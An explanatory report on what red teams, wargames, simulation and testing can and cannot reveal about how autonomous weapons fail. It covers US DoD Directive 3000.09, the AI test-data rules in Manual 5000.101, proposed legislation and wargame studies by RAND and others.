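# What military red-team and wargame methods can and cannot reveal about autonomous weapon failure

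## How autonomous weapons fail and how militaries look for failure

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can pick a target and attack it without a further human decision. Navies have had such guns for decades as a last defence against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. Newer designs include drones that recognise vehicles or people by machine learning, which uses software that has learned from examples rather than rules written by programmers.

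Militaries look for failures in autonomous weapons in several ways. Officers talk through scenarios around a table or play wargames. Specialists attack the weapon as an enemy would, engineers simulate it on computers, researchers watch operators at work, and crews fire it on a range. After an accident, investigators reconstruct what happened. A drone could attack the wrong convoy in a wargame or on a test range, but the two failures would support very different conclusions.

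Most of the published material is American and takes its vocabulary from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

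### Who selects the target

DoD calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy, for example, is launched by a crew towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. The label depends on what the operator still decides, not on how the weapon travels. A pilot could fly a drone by hand to a village, and it would still count as autonomous if it were then left to choose which truck to hit. A drone that steers itself for an hour doesn't count if it then hits the one truck its operator marked.

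An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon because it needs no permission to fire. However, its operators have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can shoot at incoming missiles on its own while a sailor stands by to stop it. Meeting the definition does not guarantee that the sailor can stop the gun in the seconds available.

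In DoD's terms, a semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so an operator who sends a weapon to find any tank of a certain model is not using it semi-autonomously.

"Fire and forget" missiles are the usual example of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) puts certain guided missiles in this category, which it also calls "human in the loop". Some of these missiles fly to the target's expected location before switching on the seeker, the sensor that guides them in. The missile makes the final choice of target, but DoD still counts it as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the target they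 selected. The label therefore depends partly on what the crew does and how recent their information is. If they fire on an old position report, the missile may home in on a ferry instead, and no test of the missile alone would reveal that risk.

The terms are less settled outside DoD. Diplomats have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same disagreement in the American debate and wants DoD to update its terms, not replace them. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want a larger change. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the think tank CSIS, they argue that the definition should also cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, because readers still picture a drone or a munition. They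 use the term inconsistently themselves, calling Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" just after writing that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

### What counts as a failure

DoD defines failure broadly, as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, poor communications, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks, supply-chain tampering and unforeseen battlefield situations. A weapon that does not work as intended has therefore failed even if its crew or the enemy caused the problem.

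An unintended engagement is a narrower category than a failure. DoD defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures never lead to one. For example, a drone that loses its link and falls into the sea has failed without attacking anything. Because the definition depends on human intention, some cases are awkward to classify. If a commander orders a strike on a building in the false belief that it is a headquarters, and the weapon hits that building, the engagement was arguably intended, however bad the result.

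The Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Otherwise, a weapon that never fires would pass, because it would record no unintended engagements. The definition gives no number for "acceptable", but it implies that testers have to report together both how often the weapon attacks what it should leave alone and how often it leaves alone what it should attack. Designers can usually improve one rate by worsening the other, for instance by making the weapon hold fire unless its software scores a match at 0.95 or higher, instead of 0.80.

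All this depends on written requirements for what the weapon should do, which are often missing or inadequate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) criticises requirements for autonomous behaviour that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. With a requirement like that, two competent testers can watch the same trial and disagree about whether the weapon failed.

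### Six classes of failure

DoD's list of causes is open-ended and in no particular order. Six classes are easier to work with:

- wrong perception of a target
- conditions outside the training data
- enemy deception or jamming
- breakdown between operator and machine
- unexpected interaction among systems
- software, hardware or communication faults

The simplest kind of failure is misperception, in which the software mislabels an image or radar return, for example by classifying a tractor as an armoured carrier. Some of these errors occur even in ordinary conditions with ordinary targets.

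Conditions outside the training data cause a different sort of mistake. A recogniser trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow, or on tanks whose crews have welded cages over the turrets. The error rate from earlier tests no longer applies, yet the software may still report high confidence. Test officials at the Department of Defense say one of their main difficulties is that "black box" components, whose workings they cannot inspect, perform in unknown ways in scenarios they have not tested. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so a weapon can be very reliable without being robust. A weapon's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers intend it to work and have shown that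 it does.

Decoys imitate targets, spoofing feeds the weapon false signals, and jamming drowns out real signals with noise. Unlike bad weather, these conditions are chosen by an enemy who studies the weapon and changes methods after seeing what works. A failure rate measured against last year's decoys may therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform against this year's.

The interaction between operator and weapon can fail even when every component works. The operator may think the weapon needs permission to fire when it is in automatic mode, approve a wrong recommendation out of habit, or switch off a weapon that was responding correctly.

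Systems can likewise interact in unexpected ways without a fault in any one of them. Two drones that each attack the nearest target may dive on the same vehicle and leave the next one alone. A sensor network may pass a doubtful radar track to a missile battery whose software treats it as confirmed. DoD requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but the number of possible combinations is very large. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, by CSIS's count, and manages them with battlefield software called Delta. Four hundred types make 79,800 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or software versions. Even though most of those pairs will never meet in the air, the rest are far too many to test one by one. Bondar and Mande's argument about targeting software also applies, because testing a munition on its own will not reveal that the software gives it the wrong coordinates,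 which it then hits exactly.

Software, hardware and communication faults, such as coding errors, stuck fins and lost radio links, occur in every kind of weapon. Engineers have dealt with these faults the longest. Most drones now in use depend on a continuous link to an operator, and distance, terrain or electronic warfare can cut it.

One accident can involve several classes of failure. For example, jamming could cut a drone's link, a coding error could then send it into the wrong fallback mode, and the operator could fail to notice because the screen has frozen. An investigator who stops at the jamming may miss a cause more worth fixing.

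### The methods

In a tabletop exercise, officers and officials talk through what they would do in a scenario, such as their drones losing contact near a border. No forces or equipment move.

A wargame adds an opponent. People make decisions for opposing sides, and umpires or rules determine the outcome of each round, which designers call adjudication. Many tabletop exercises are simple wargames. In both, the autonomous weapon is usually a paragraph in the scenario or a rule in the game, so it behaves as the designers assumed it would.

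A red team is a group assigned to act as the adversary or to find ways a plan or system can fail. Officers who play the enemy in a wargame are a red team, and so are hackers who break into a control station or engineers who paint patterns on a truck to fool a recognition system. Their work differs greatly, but they share this assignment, and a red team can carry it out within any of the other methods.

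Test staff classify simulations and trials by which parts are real. In live testing, real people operate real systems, though the warheads may be dummies. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, such as a flight simulator. In constructive simulation, a computer model simulates both the people and the systems, and can repeat a battle thousands of times. One event can combine all three types, and the pilot of a live aircraft may, for example, see simulated enemies on the radar display. Autonomous weapons fit this scheme a little awkwardly because it assumes that people make the decisions. The software that will choose targets in the field can also run inside a constructive simulation, where the decision-maker is real but everything it senses is simulated.

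Testing also differs by purpose. In developmental testing, usually under controlled conditions, engineers look for faults during design, check the weapon against its specifications and change it when it falls short. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out the mission with the weapon, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A seeker that meets its specification by detecting a tank at three kilometres on a clear range may be nearly useless to a tired crew facing tanks under camouflage nets. Within DoD, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing independently of the programs that build the weapons. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before DoD fields them, and they draw on results from both kinds of testing.

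### What evidence of failure can do

Militaries can use these methods to show that a failure is possible, estimate how often it happens, explain its cause, and predict its consequences. Few methods are good for more than two of these purposes.

One sound example, such as a weapon locking on to an ambulance on a test range, is enough to show that a failure is possible. But the example has to come from the weapon or a faithful copy of it. When umpires in a wargame rule that a drone has hit an ambulance, the players learn only that somebody found this plausible. With any method, a trial without a failure is weak evidence that the failure cannot happen, because the trial may have been too short or too easy.

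Estimating how often a weapon fails requires counting both failures and opportunities to fail, and those opportunities have to resemble the ones in real use. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If a tenth of the vehicles in a trial appear in fog, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent. In a campaign where half the vehicles appear in fog, the same recogniser's error rate is 10.5 per cent. A red team's tally is even less reliable as an estimate of the failure rate in service, because a good red team deliberately seeks out conditions, such as fog, in which failure is more likely.

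Investigators need to know what caused a failure because different causes require different repairs. A drone that mistakenly hits a tractor may need more training images, a radio that resists jamming, a clearer operator screen or a corrected line of code. To identify the cause, investigators need records of what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it, or a way to rerun the event with one condition changed, such as removing the snow or the jamming. This is harder with machine-learned software, because engineers can sometimes reproduce a mistake at will and still not know which feature of the image caused it.

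The consequences of a failure depend largely on how people respond, such as whether a commander halts the operation or the other side takes a stray strike for a deliberate one. A test on a firing range cannot show how a foreign government would react. DoD's standard refers to "the probability and consequences of failures", so a failure rate alone cannot show that a weapon meets it. One wrong engagement in a thousand may be tolerable for a gun that defends a ship in empty ocean, but the same rate would probably rule out using the gun under an airline route.

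## What US rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded

The January 2023 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and doctrine that together provide "sufficient confidence" on three points. An autonomous weapon must work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or seek the operator's input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive does not require proof that the weapon will never attack the wrong target.

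The 2012 version required the same measures to "ensure" these results, which no finite set of tests can do. Testers could reach the 2023 version's "sufficient confidence", but DoD does not quantify it or explain how to measure it. The change in wording may matter less than it seems, because the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

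The Department of Defense (DoD) wants weapons tested to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so weapons whose mistakes could do more harm need more evidence. DoD makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive contains no such thresholds. The duty to test also covers semi-autonomous weapons and applies whichever purchasing route a program takes.

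The White House's 90-day deadline for DoD to update the directive passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether DoD has issued a new text. A statute requires DoD to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but does not require it to tell the public. This section describes the 2023 rules.

### Two approvals

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons, takes that seat. In the largest programs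 formal development starts at "Milestone B", when DoD commits to engineering a particular design. In others it starts after the preliminary design review. The officials have to verify the following:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its training allow it |
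| Limits of time and area | The design keeps attacks within them | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and cyber protections are in place, with monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in such conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
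| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The officials check for risk to non-targets as a separate item only at the first approval, when the weapon may be little more than drawings and software. At the second approval, they check that crews can use the weapon with care and within the law of war. That check should also cover risk to non-targets, but it doesn't require a measured rate of wrong engagements.

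The testing requirement is also limited because it sets no pass mark. Before fielding, tests must "assess" the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness, and must have "demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The three approving officials could read that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in fifty and still approve it if they thought the mission justified it. DOT&E, the independent test office, evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard and sits on the working group that advises the three officials, but it has no vote.

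DoD counts a weapon as fielded when it makes the weapon available for operational use "(rather than testing, exercises, or experiments)". A prototype sent on a real operation counts as fielded, but a service can fire an autonomous weapon on a range or take it to a large exercise without the second approval. If formal development has not begun, the service does not need the first approval either. Some exemption of this kind is unavoidable, because officials need evidence from testing to review a weapon. But an exercise may put hundreds of soldiers near a weapon that no senior official has reviewed. This could become more common if DoD takes the advice of Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande at CSIS to start experimenting with autonomy in its training and exercises now.

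### Exemptions, changes and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which DoD intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only equipment
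- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, for example by disabling an engine with microwaves

Ship-defence guns like the Phalanx fall under the second exemption. DoD added the third in 2023, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. A weapon restricted to attacking equipment can still endanger people, such as the driver of a truck. The Congressional Research Service says the senior review also covers some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts them.

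An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and legal review. DoD also wants program offices to explain in writing why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

The first exemption depends on how DoD intends to use the weapon, which can differ from what the weapon can do. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack. Used that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review, but changing its settings and operating procedure may be enough to make it a weapon that does. DoD forbids commanders to make such a change without approval, but that rule governs only people's conduct. Testers who examined the weapon only in its approved mode would have learned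 little about how it behaves in the other.

A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if it differs "substantially" in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures DoD expects from the enemy, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. DoD does not define "substantially". A developer may retrain a weapon's image recogniser on new images every few weeks, and each retraining changes the algorithm in some sense. Reviewing every retraining would take up nearly all of the officials' time, but if they reviewed none, the weapon in service could gradually become very different from the one they approved.

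If an enemy starts using new decoys against an unchanged weapon, the rule does not seem to require a new senior review, because it applies to modified weapons. The service that owns the weapon must instead monitor the weapon's surroundings for changes that call for more testing. How well this works depends on how quickly someone notices the decoys and how long the extra tests take.

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". On a plain reading, the waiver removes the two approvals but not the duty to test. However, senior officials no longer have to look at the test results before troops get the weapon.

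### What outsiders know about actual reviews

In March 2019, about six years after the directive was issued, a DoD spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes this statement alongside the department's later answers. The statement is consistent with officials following the directive, because the exemptions cover defensive systems such as Phalanx, which were the US weapons with the longest history of autonomy.

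By 2023 DoD had stopped answering questions about weapon reviews. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and had nothing to add when asked whether silence was now official policy. An unnamed senior expert on autonomy said slightly more at a conference that August: "we have started that process," but the details were classified. That might mean a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group had begun to meet.

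The directive sets conditions for offensive, fully autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Tan goes further and thinks the natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon, while noting that DoD has never said so directly. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. The directive also does not require a human operator in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator. A DoD official nonetheless claimed in June 2026, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

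Congress has used the annual defence acts to give itself more access than the public has. The act for fiscal 2024 began requiring DoD to explain changes to the directive. The act for 2025 added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due until the end of 2029, and the act for 2026 added notice of any waiver. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that the notice must identify the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long DoD expects it to last. It must be unclassified and sent within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also point out that DoD need not send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so a temporary exception could run for years without fresh scrutiny.

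All of this goes to committees, and people outside government do not know whether any weapon has completed a senior review, whether officials have rejected one, or whether a Deputy Secretary has ever signed a waiver. They also do not know what evidence has persuaded the officials, which is the most serious gap for judging test methods. Without an example, they cannot tell whether officials have based "sufficient confidence" on thousands of trials or on a persuasive briefing.

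### Test data that developers never see

DoD is more specific about how to test the software. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, usually cited as Manual 5000.101, took effect in December 2024 and applies to all AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including secret programs. (Live-fire testing examines how much damage weapons do and how much vehicles can survive.) DOT&E wrote the manual and can approve departures from it for the systems it oversees.

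At its core, the manual divides data into four sets. Developers teach the software with a training set, and nobody may use it to judge how the weapon would perform in operations. A validation set, drawn from the same population, lets developers check how learning is going and adjust settings. They then measure the finished model on a test set, which they share with testers so that both measure the same thing. The fourth set, the independent test set, shares no items with the other three, and testers withhold it from the developers.

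Withholding test data guards against lucky scores as well as cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which would be right 90 per cent of the time in the long run, scores them all on the same 400 images and submits the best. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, at about 93 per cent, although that version is no better than the others. On images that weren't used to choose it, its expected score is 90 per cent.

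The independent set must also represent real operations, allow for false or faulty inputs, and include examples unlike anything in the training data. Under the manual, it can mix real and synthetic data and is expected to grow. These rules are demanding, but they have limits. Two successive frames from the same video are different items, so a ban on shared items would not by itself stop near-copies from appearing in both training and test data. The scenarios must be existing ones, such as those DoD uses for defence planning, which makes the test hard to rig but limits it to surprises planners have already imagined. Each time testers report detailed results, developers learn something about the hidden set, which is one reason for it to keep growing.

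The manual requires testers to examine the model inside the weapon, with its sensors, other software and crew, even if it scores well on data. One reason is that engineers often shrink a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the smaller version may make different mistakes. Another is that training involves chance, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. The manual also has rules on simulation, the work of operators and attacks on the AI.

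DoD wrote these procedures mainly for supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, such as pictures marked "tank" or "bus". The 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards; generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots; and "other advanced types of AI". DoD promises to extend the manual to these once methods for testing them mature.

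That leaves out a lot. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train software to manoeuvre a drone or coordinate a swarm, because nobody can label the right move for every moment of a fight. A weapon that uses it would still have to meet the directive's general standard, but the manual has no procedures for showing that it does. Language models may fall outside both the directive and the manual. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, as in the war in Iran. If a model only recommends targets to a person, DoD may not regard it as a weapon system, and the directive does not apply to AI outside weapon systems.

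### Money for the test office

DOT&E sets the standards for realistic operational testing of these weapons, approves the test plans for major programs and others it oversees, and independently judges whether the results provide sufficient confidence. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that DoD proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its fiscal 2027 budget request. In the same request, DoD asked for roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which CSIS says started in late 2025 with $225 million. Congress decides what to spend, but DoD was planning for far more autonomous weapons and a much smaller office to check them.

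The department argues more broadly that delay is dangerous too. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about AI adoption in general, not defending a cut to the test office. But his argument is relevant to testing, because troops go without a weapon for an extra year if it spends that year being tested.

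Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, made the opposite case in a letter to Hegseth about the coming update of the directive. Gallego (2026) warned that shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy could provoke a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked whether DoD had assessed this risk and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article later that month.

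Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned about the update and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. He has a point, since no commander wants a drone that crashes, and troops notice that kind of failure at once. But an independent test office is there to find errors that troops could miss. For example, a recogniser that mistakes one bus in a few thousand for a troop carrier might seem perfectly reliable to every unit that uses it.

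### Attempts to write the review into law

The senior review is department policy, which DoD can change on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the review in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to Liang, the draft would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and DoD to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both would help investigators, who often lack these data.

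The committee took most of its language from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced, the bill is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would start the first review before prototyping, so fewer experimental weapons could be developed without one. Approvals would expire after three years, limiting how far a weapon can drift before its approval lapses. But the under secretary for research and engineering alone would conduct both reviews, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. That under secretary already oversees weapons research and developmental testing, and so would be judging work from the same part of the department.

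The bill also has an unusual exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. Such a weapon could be exempt from the bill's requirements if the defence secretary, after a review, found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. The comparison is sensible, but it would require error rates for both weapons under the same conditions, which testers seldom have.

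Coons and Reed's proposal would also restore the wording "shall ensure", which DoD softened in 2023. DOT&E would have to ensure that every covered weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, whether or not the office already oversees the program. It would be responsible for more weapons and, if Congress accepted DoD's budget request, would have a third as much money.

The House's lighter version requires DoD to update its policy within a year and to include procedures for identifying the commanders and operators responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text is far more detailed but does not directly address the waiver, so it is uncertain whether DoD could still skip the review in an emergency.

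The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the separate spending bill, refers to the authorisation act as S. 4784, a Senate bill number. It is unclear whether the final act will include the Senate's review, the House's looser instruction or neither.

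## Tabletop exercises and wargames

Two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote the rules of the first modern wargame in the 1820s. Armies have used wargames ever since to train officers and try out plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the handbook from NATO's transformation command, and US joint planning doctrine all require players to face the consequences of their decisions. NATO does not count an event as a wargame if software makes all the decisions.

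So a wargame is a way of studying people, even when its subject is an autonomous weapon.

### How designers build a game

A sponsor, usually a senior officer or official, starts with a problem. In one of NATO's sample problems, a staff does not understand how to use autonomous surveillance where satellite navigation is unavailable. The sponsor and the designer agree on an aim and, if they follow NATO's advice, no more than three or four objectives. The designer then writes a scenario that sets out the forces, the political background and what each side knows.

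Players join teams that represent the opposing sides, and sometimes allies, armed groups or civilians. NATO lets the game's director restrict what the enemy team may do, to keep the game on its objectives. These restrictions can also remove the surprises that the enemy team is there to provide, which critics said happened in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

A wargame proceeds in moves, each of which may represent a few minutes or several months, and adjudicators decide the result of each move before the next begins. A tabletop exercise can be much looser. The UK handbook counts a discussion as a game only if the players face opposition and have to deal with the consequences of their choices.

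The handbook describes four ways to adjudicate. Suppose a team sends an autonomous drone to attack tanks on a road that refugees are also using. In free adjudication, an umpire decides from experience what the drone hits. In rigid adjudication, the umpire follows fixed rules, for instance by rolling a die and looking up the result in a table. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire follows the same kind of rules but may overrule the result. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires argue about the likely result until they agree.

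Umpires sometimes soften extreme results to keep a game on course, and the UK handbook warns that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. The risk is greater in a game about weapon failure. If a die roll determines that the drone has hit a refugee bus, and the umpire overrules it because the afternoon's schedule depends on a successful strike, the players never face the event that the sponsor most needed to study.

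Analysts record each team's decisions and the reasons for them, and NATO recommends at least one or two analysts per team. JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, says the reasons matter as much as the result. For example, two teams may both switch a weapon to manual control, one because it distrusts the software and the other because it fears a court martial. Better target recognition would change only the first team's decision.

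### Where the weapon's mistakes come from

Suppose a navy uses a wargame to estimate how often a new drone mistakes fishing boats for missile boats. The game's designer has no test data and guesses that the drone errs one time in twenty. Whenever the drone inspects a fishing boat, the players roll a twenty-sided die, and the drone attacks on a 1. After 400 inspections, they will have seen about 20 wrongful attacks. That is a rate of about 5 per cent, which is the designer's guess. If the real drone errs one time in five, the game cannot reveal it, because the game uses no real cameras, boats or recognition software.

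The die also leaves out any pattern in the drone's mistakes. Each roll is independent, so in the game the drone is no more likely to misread the same boat again than to misread any other. A real recogniser may misread the same boat on every pass because of the shape of its mast. The designer could write a rule for that too, but only after learning about the fault from another source.

Changing the method of adjudication does not help. An expert umpire relies on existing beliefs about drones, and a computer uses a number that someone entered. Data from a firing range would be a better input, but the game would then repeat the range's error rate, along with any flaws in how testers measured it. NATO tells designers to use current and credible combat tables and not to trust those from hobby games without checking their sources. A designer could connect the drone's real software to the game,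 but the software would need simulated images as input, and its mistakes would depend on how realistic those images were.

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some fully autonomous. Players fought two company-sized battles between US and Russian forces, one as a baseline and one with the AI. The enemy could easily exploit the weaknesses of the remotely operated vehicles. But the researchers had written vulnerability to countermeasures such as jamming into the rules, so this result at least partly reflects their assumptions.

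The players' use of the robots is more informative. They sent the robots ahead as armed scouts, and often openly as bait. A vehicle used as bait will spend much of its life close to an enemy who has seen it first. Engineers who expected it to fight alongside tanks might never have tested it under those conditions. Tarraf and colleagues suggest using such games to help write specifications, because operators and engineers can discuss a system's limits before anyone builds it.

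A game can also show the consequences of known facts that nobody had put together. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Grierson discovered that the plan would not work, although he had learned nothing new about the ships themselves.

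Wargame designers can't write rules for behaviour they haven't imagined. In a 1950 speech to the US Naval War College, Admiral Chester Nimitz said the college had played the war against Japan so often that nothing in the war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He may have exaggerated for his audience, but the exception is relevant because the attacks were a new way for a weapon to behave.

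### What players do when a weapon errs

A wargame can reveal gaps in how people would respond to an autonomous weapon's failure, even when the failure is invented. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) notes that players often have to make decisions nobody anticipated before the game can continue. Suppose an umpire announces that an autonomous drone has sunk a neutral country's ferry. The players now have to decide whether to ground every drone that runs the same software, and someone has to call the neutral government. If nobody at the table knows who has the authority to do either, the planners have found a real gap.

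*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a crisis in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had many such systems, and China also had a fictional AI called Laoshi that advised its commanders. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

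Early in the game, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The US team said it might have attacked Chinese aircraft carriers next.

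None of the weapons in this account attacks the wrong target. *NDU Press (2023)* distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unintended event, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but misjudges how the other will see the act. RAND's players escalated inadvertently. China may have thought it safe to shoot down uncrewed aircraft, but this led to the loss of a submarine crew. RAND also attributes some of the escalation to the speed of autonomous systems.

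RAND found that players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This matters to testers because a commander might switch a weapon to automatic for political reasons when the tactical situation does not call for it. Officials who exempt a weapon from senior review because of its intended use may not consider political signalling.

Other conclusions from the game are weaker. Laoshi did not exist, so somebody had to invent its orders. The American team's confusion about the lone destroyer is evidence that people can misread a strange order, but not that a real military AI would give one. RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the allied side, and more likely when those roles are reversed, as on the Chinese side. But only one team played each arrangement, so the game cannot separate the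 effect of the arrangement from the temperament of the players. A different Chinese team might have called off the blockade. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. One play is enough to show that such a chain of events is worth planning for, but not how likely it is.

### A misfire in the script

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled game with 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, divided into 48 teams. The players acted as senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, Chinese maritime militia in small boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan and harass its ships. The group has a new AI system that can run all its defences and, according to the briefing, has passed every required test.

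In the first of two moves, the teams recommended whether the AI should choose targets and decide to fire, choose targets but leave the decision to fire to a person, or do neither. The researchers had told some teams, picked at random, that the AI assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had trained with the AI.

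In the second move, the president had switched the system on, whatever the teams had recommended. A US destroyer fired on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The teams then planned a response to China, whose stance was again assigned at random as either trying to escalate or content with the status quo.

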